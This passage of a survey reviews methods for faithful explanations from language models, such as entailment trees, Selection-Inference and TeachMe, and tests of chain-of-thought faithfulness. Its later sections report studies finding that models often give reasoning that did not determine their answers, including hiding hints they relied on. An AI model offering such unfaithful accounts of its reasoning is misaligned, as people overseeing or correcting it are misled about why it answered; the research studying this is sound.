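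The checks still helped. Without the check that compared each formula with its sentence, the share of translations that passed the remaining checks but were wrong rose from 10.7% to 28.0%. Xu and colleagues' loop gives priority to the prover's verdict, so it can also keep a revision that fixes a formal error but changes the meaning. They found three such cases in the mathematical problems they tested, and a checker had flagged the change in two of them.

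### The choice of logic

A translation can also lose meaning because the logic has no convenient way to express it. First-order logic, the basis of the formulas above, has symbols for "every", "some", "and", "not" and "if … then", but none for "ought" or "may". Somebody obliged to submit an assignment is surely permitted to submit it, but in first-order logic this inference requires an extra fact linking obligation to permission.

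In *Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI*, Farjami, Redondi and Valentino (2026) adapted Faithful-Refiner to work with four logics. One is first-order logic. Another, KD, has symbols for obligation and permission, and a built-in rule that whatever is obligatory is permitted. The other two handle obligations that depend on circumstances, including what someone should do after breaking another obligation.

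To compare them, Farjami and colleagues created BENR (Bioethical Explanations and Normative Reasoning), a dataset of 103 examples. Forty-seven use reasoning patterns typical of medical ethics. The other 56 include logic puzzles, everyday generalisations with exceptions, and commonsense inferences adapted from e-SNLI.

GPT-4o with KD had the highest success rate, proving 80 of the 103 explanations (77.67%) within three revisions. First-order logic did worse overall and took the most computing time, though its translations had fewer syntax errors. It was still the best choice for commonsense examples, while the other logics were better for ethics, for "must" and "may", and for rules with exceptions. A proof rate therefore depends partly on how well the logic suits the subject.

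In one BENR example, a patient severely confused by a fever refuses a simple, life-saving treatment. The premise includes two principles, respect for autonomy and the promotion of wellbeing, and the hypothesis is that you ought to give the treatment. According to the explanation, the refusal isn't autonomous, so it doesn't count against treatment, and the reason to treat remains.

The first proof attempt failed in every logic, and GPT-4o's repairs differed between logics. With first-order logic, it added an exception, so that a refusal is normally a reason not to treat unless the patient lacks mental competence. With KD, it added a rule that you ought to give the treatment when the life-saving benefit is the main consideration and the reason against treatment no longer applies.

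The KD rule is close to "if the explanation holds, so does the hypothesis". It supplies the step from reasons to an obligation, which is the step someone who disagreed with the conclusion would most likely question. The first-order repair is more specific about when a refusal counts. This is a single example, but it illustrates how a logic can make proofs easier to complete without improving the explanations.

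## Whether the structure shows how the model reached its answer

A valid entailment tree is not necessarily faithful to how a model chose its answer. EntailmentWriter, for example, builds trees for answers it did not choose, because Dalvi and colleagues include the correct answer in its input. Suppose a quiz program has memorised that the answer to the chocolate question is "its shape", and EntailmentWriter then builds the tree about melting. The tree would be a reasonable argument for the answer, but the quiz program did not use that argument to reach it.

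Tafjord and colleagues use "faithful" in a weaker sense, closer to validity, to mean that the answer follows from the chain of reasoning. But in their system, Entailer, the answer also depends on the tree, because Entailer chooses the answer with the best tree.

### Choosing the answer with the best tree

Like NELLIE, Entailer builds a tree for each option of a multiple-choice question. The same language model writes the premises, estimates whether each is true, and estimates whether the step holds. The score of a tree is

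score = score of the step × product of the scores of its premises

If a premise has a tree of its own, Entailer uses that tree's score when it is higher than the direct estimate.

Suppose the question is whether a suit of armour or a wooden shield conducts electricity. The two premises about armour come from Tafjord and colleagues, but the shield and all the scores are invented.

| | Suit of armour | Wooden shield |
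|---|---|---|
| Direct estimate for the hypothesis | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| First premise | A suit of armour is made of metal: 0.97 | A shield is a kind of armour: 0.90 |
| Second premise | Metals conduct electricity: 0.98 | Armour conducts electricity: 0.70 |
| Step | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Tree | 0.90 | 0.57 |

The model would choose the shield if it answered directly, but Entailer chooses the armour, so the tree determines the answer here. If the score for "A suit of armour is made of metal" fell to 0.5, the armour's tree would score 0.47, and Entailer would switch to the shield unless it found another proof.

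The tree doesn't show why the model gives one premise a score of 0.97 and another 0.70. This matters most when a premise nearly repeats the hypothesis, because the tree's score is then little more than the direct estimate for the same claim. Tafjord and colleagues examined 51 questions that Entailer got wrong and the direct method got right, and attributed 20% of these errors to such near-repetitions.

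The model chose the armour over the shield because the armour's tree scored 0.90 and the shield's scored 0.57, so a reader also needs the losing tree to understand the choice.

The system loses even this limited guarantee if it picks the most confident answer from either method, as one version tested by Tafjord and colleagues did. If the direct estimate for the shield were 0.95, that version would choose the shield, although the armour has the better tree. The chosen answer lacked the best tree 16.8% of the time on OpenBookQA and 14.2% of the time on QuaRTz, two sets of science questions. Accuracy didn't improve significantly, so there was little reason to give up the guarantee.

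Readers can check NELLIE's leaves against a source, which they can't do with Entailer's, but the finished tree doesn't show all of NELLIE's selection process. Weir and colleagues use a filter that discards a proposed pair of premises if a language model rates either as probably false, and the tree contains no record of the discarded pairs. NELLIE's search also has a time limit, so an option can win simply because the search found no proof for its rivals in time.

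### Limiting what each step can use

Another design restricts the information available to each step. Creswell, Shanahan and Higgins (2022), in *Selection-Inference*, divide every step between two prompts to a language model:

```
context = the supplied facts
repeat a fixed number of times:
    select facts from context, given the question
    write a conclusion, given only the selected facts
    add the conclusion to context
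answer = the last conclusion
```

In one example, the question is what colour Greg is. The model selects the facts that Brian is a lion and that Brian is white, and concludes that lions are white. It then selects that conclusion and the fact that Greg is a lion, and concludes that Greg is white. If the context also mentioned a green lion, the selections would show which lion the answer depended on.

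The model can't invent facts during selection, because it only ranks statements already in the context. The second prompt contains neither the question nor the unselected facts, so the model can't skip the selection and answer the question directly. *Faithful Reasoning Using Large Language Models* (2022) also separates selection from inference, and it takes the last inference as the answer.

However, the selection prompt does contain the question and the whole context. A model could in effect choose an answer at that point and then select facts that lead to it, and the trace would look the same as if it hadn't. The model also keeps what it learned in training when it responds to the second prompt, so a conclusion may rest partly on knowledge outside the selected facts.

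The table compares the accuracy, in percent, of Entailer and Selection-Inference with that of the same models answering directly. Weir and colleagues report no such comparison for NELLIE.

| System and questions | Answer from the structure | Direct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Entailer, OpenBookQA | 75.2 | 75.2 |
| Entailer, QuaRTz | 75.4 | 74.1 |
| Selection-Inference, ten logic tasks | 58.8 | 2.9 (written) or 57.3 (chosen from a list) |

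Entailer's trees did not reduce accuracy, but they took about six minutes per question. How much Selection-Inference gains depends heavily on which baseline it is compared with. The direct method scored 2.9% when the model had to write the exact answer, as Selection-Inference does, and 57.3% on the easier task of ranking the options. Chain-of-thought prompting scored 41.3% with written answers. The restriction on each step therefore seems to have helped, though much less than the comparison with 2.9% suggests.

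Choosing the answer by its tree doesn't guarantee a good tree either. *Enhancing Systematic Decompositional Natural Language Inference Using Informal Logic* aims for a system that is "right for the right reasons", and compares its system, TREEWISE, with two simpler prompting methods on WorldTree facts. Of those two, the method that writes the whole tree at once gave slightly more correct answers than the other but worse trees (66.4 against 69.5 on GPT-4's rating of the weakest step).

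### Changing the explanation to see if the answer changes

When a model writes both an explanation and an answer, nothing in the design ensures that the explanation reflects how the model reached the answer, so agreement between the two is weak evidence that it does. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) points out that a consistent chain could come from real step-by-step reasoning or from an explanation made to fit the answer. To tell these apart, researchers delete or alter part of the explanation, keep the question the same, and have the model answer again.

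For the armour question, a researcher could change "Metals conduct electricity" to "Metals do not conduct electricity". If the model still chooses the armour, it probably didn't rely on that premise, though it might have recognised the new premise as false and ignored it. Deleting a fact is ambiguous too, because another fact may support the same conclusion, as the mention of newlyweds does in the park-bench pair. The most informative edits imply a specific new answer that the model would be unlikely to give by accident.

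#### Results for free text

*Lie to Me* (2026) reviews several versions of this test for chains of thought, including cutting the chain short, adding mistakes, paraphrasing it, and training a model to unlearn particular steps. Another kind of test puts a hint in the question and checks whether the model mentions using it. According to *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), experiments published in 2025 found that when reasoning models relied on a hint, they mentioned it less than 20% of the time. A reader of those chains would usually have missed what decided the answer.

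Han, Lee and Do (2026), in *RFEval*, tested 12 open reasoning models on 7,186 problems in seven areas, including logic, law and code. They started each model's reasoning with a plausible but flawed argument for a wrong answer, then let the model continue. To count as faithful, a model had to meet two conditions:

- Its reasoning and answer had to agree, with and without the planted argument, unless it explicitly identified the flaw that made it change course.
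- The planted argument had to change the position taken in its later reasoning or its answer.

By this standard, 49.7% of the outputs were unfaithful, mostly because they failed the first condition. Failures were most common in maths and code. Accuracy was a poor indicator of faithfulness, and adding reinforcement learning to a model's training could reduce faithfulness even when accuracy did not fall.

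The second condition is debatable because a model seems to fail it even if it spots the planted mistake, explains it and returns to its original answer, as a careful reasoner would. Since most failures came from the first condition, this flaw probably doesn't explain the overall result. The test also leaves out most commercial models, whose developers often prevent users from editing the reasoning.

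Another weakness of editing text is that the model can reread the altered text and adjust to it. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, compared text editing with activation patching, which leaves the text alone and changes the numbers the network computes as it processes a step. They used puzzles that require looking up two to six linked facts about made-up names. Where the model had written an intermediate name, they replaced these numbers with those from a run with a different name, then checked whether the final answer changed to the one the new name implied.

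In Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane's tests of Qwen3-4B, a small open model, patching produced the predicted answer 76.9% of the time, compared with 11.3% for patching a random place. Editing the text produced it 88.2% of the time. They conclude that text edits overstate faithfulness, most of all on the easiest puzzles, where the two methods differed by 20 points. Part of the difference may come from patching itself, which succeeded only 83% of the time even on the original fact in the prompt.

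The smaller Qwen3-1.7B relied much less on its written steps, and its rate under patching fell from 68% on two-step puzzles to 30% on six-step puzzles. Long chains from weak models may therefore be the least faithful, although these puzzles are much simpler than ordinary reasoning.

#### Results for structured explanations

Explicit structure makes intervention easier, because a program can work out what answer an edited structure implies. In *Breaking the Chain*, Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) had 12 models produce a structure and then an answer on four tasks. They then edited the structure and asked for a new answer. The table gives percentages averaged across the 12 models.

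| Task | Structure | Answer matches the structure before the edit | Answer matches before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grading chemistry answers | Checklist | 63 | 46 |
| Checking claims | Answers to smaller questions | 70 | 46 |
| Checking statements against tables | Database query | 29 | 22 |
| Predicting a program's output | Record of each variable's value | 46 | 23 |

The edit often didn't change the models' answers when they could solve the problem without the structure. The largest model, with 235 billion parameters, gave answers that matched its own record of a program's variables 74% of the time. Its answers matched the record both before and after an edit only 16% of the time, presumably because it could work out the output from the program itself. Greater ability can therefore make a structure less faithful, which is the reverse of the pattern in the lookup puzzles.

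Models were also more likely to follow an edit that introduced a mistake than one that corrected a mistake. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to supervise a model by correcting its checklist. The comparison isn't quite fair, because corrections were possible only where the model had already made a mistake, and those cases were probably harder. Still, the result suggests that the models weren't ignoring edits just because they detected errors in them.

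The problem largely disappeared when a separate program worked out the answer from the model's structure. Entailer uses the same remedy, with a fixed rule that turns its trees into an answer.

Senatorov, Vafin and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Chain-of-Thought*, trained four small models to write graphs that a program can run. For the faithfulness tests, the models also stated an answer separately, and training rewarded them when it matched the graph's result. One set of arithmetic problems redefined symbols such as "+" and "×", so that a memorised answer would be wrong. Under the new definitions, 44.3% of Qwen3-4B's graphs gave the right answer when run, but only 0.2% of its stated answers were right, and 42.0% matched the answers to the original problems. The model apparently often answered from memory even after writing a correct graph.

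When models had only a few examples to follow, their stated answers to ProofWriter's true-or-false questions matched the graph both before and after an edit in 28.8% of cases. Training on correct graphs raised this to 49.4%, and reinforcement learning raised it to 52.4%. Random answers would match both times in about 25% of cases, so the models given only examples were barely above chance, and results varied widely between models. EntailmentBank was part of the same project but has no faithfulness score, because its hypothesis already contains the answer and the model has none to choose.

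Senatorov and colleagues describe their models as more faithful than ordinary chains of thought, but they compared faithfulness only among methods that produce graphs. None of the experiments above edits both prose and graphs written by the same model for the same questions, and no such experiment seems to have been published. The percentages for free text and graphs aren't comparable because the tasks, models and definitions all differ.

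A fair comparison would also have to allow for more than one faithful explanation. *LLMs Think with DAGs* (2026) looks for signs of graph-like dependencies inside language models and suggests that several texts could faithfully describe the same internal graph. If so, a tree and a paragraph that look different might be equally faithful.

### Whether trees help people find errors

When an answer is wrong, its tree must contain a false leaf or a step that isn't strictly valid, and a reader can look for the error one small inference at a time. In a prose explanation, the error may be in an unstated step. Dalvi and colleagues hoped that trees would let people teach a system by finding and correcting its mistakes.

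Readers seem to like short trees. Tafjord and colleagues had six people from their institute compare Entailer's one-step trees with prose explanations from Macaw, an earlier question-answering system, for 100 correct answers. The raters found that the conclusion clearly followed in more than 70% of the trees and 34% of the prose explanations. They preferred the tree 57% of the time and the prose 23% of the time. But Entailer also discards premises that it rates as false, so its explanations may not have been better because of the layout. And since all the answers were correct, the study didn't test whether trees help people notice a wrong one.

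Two studies described earlier tested what readers could do with a structure, but neither task involved correcting a system. Krishna and colleagues found that natural logic proofs helped people predict a model's label. In Parulekar and colleagues' study, students looking for the point where two lines of reasoning diverged were faster with graphs than with the original text, but no more accurate.

### Correcting a system through its trees

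*Towards Teachable Reasoning Systems* (Dalvi Mishra, Tafjord and Clark, 2022) describes TeachMe, which lets users correct Entailer's premises. In one example, a user asks whether a magnet can attract a penny, and TeachMe wrongly answers that it can, using the premise that a penny is made of magnetic metal. The user responds that a penny is made of copper. TeachMe gives the same answer again, now using the premise that a magnet can attract copper. The user marks that premise as false, and TeachMe's third answer is correct.

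TeachMe stores the corrections in a memory instead of retraining the model. For each new question, it retrieves up to five stored facts, adds them to the model's input and tries to build trees that start from them. The correction about copper later helps it answer a question about a copper pan.

Dalvi Mishra and colleagues first simulated a user who supplied the key fact for every training question that TeachMe got wrong. TeachMe's accuracy on new questions rose from 72.6% to 77.0% on OpenBookQA and from 73.6% to 75.9% on QuaRTz. Answering directly scored 75.2% and 74.1%, slightly higher than TeachMe before the feedback and slightly lower than TeachMe after it.

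They then asked eight colleagues to teach TeachMe using five questions it had answered wrongly. This took an average of 19 minutes. On 26 related questions the users hadn't seen, accuracy rose from 38% to 55%. Across all eight users, 41 answers changed from wrong to right and 7 from right to wrong. The questions came from topics chosen because TeachMe struggled with them, so the gain would probably be smaller on a typical set.

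In 71% of their actions, users supplied a missing fact or told TeachMe to use a particular one. They pointed out errors in the trees less often, marking a fact as false in 12% of their actions, a fact as irrelevant in 5% and the reasoning as bad in another 5%. A tree may have helped them see what was missing, but people can also supply a missing fact after reading a paragraph, and the study had no comparison group that was given prose explanations.

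Some of the corrections also worked for the wrong reasons, since about 20% of the answers that became right had bad trees. In another case, a right answer became wrong. TeachMe had correctly answered that salmon use gills to breathe in water, but after the teaching it retrieved the stored fact that animals can use magnetic patterns to navigate. Having this unrelated fact in the input changed the scores slightly, and the answer became "penguins". A user could not tell from the tree that the fact about navigation had caused the mistake.

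### Trust in a tidy proof

An entailment tree can also make a wrong answer look better supported than it is. NELLIE's argument that planting a tree harms an ecosystem rests on two premises that the corpus supports, so someone who checks only the sources will miss the faulty step. Prose explanations can also mislead, and Han and colleagues warn that persuasive but unfaithful reasoning could lead people to rely too much on AI systems. The sources and proof-like layout that a tree adds could make readers less inclined to check the logic.

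Unfaithful trees can also mislead users who try to correct the model. If a tree played no part in the answer, correcting a false leaf improves the explanation and gives the user reason to think the problem is solved, but the model may make the same mistake on the next question. Entailer chooses an answer based on the scores of its trees, so a correction can at least affect the choice.

Neither the ratings of Entailer's trees nor the TeachMe experiment measured trust. A suitable test would show people right and wrong answers, with the same reasoning laid out as either a tree or a paragraph, and record which answers they accept. If trees help, people should accept fewer wrong answers without rejecting more right ones. If people accept more of both, the tree layout has only made them more trusting.
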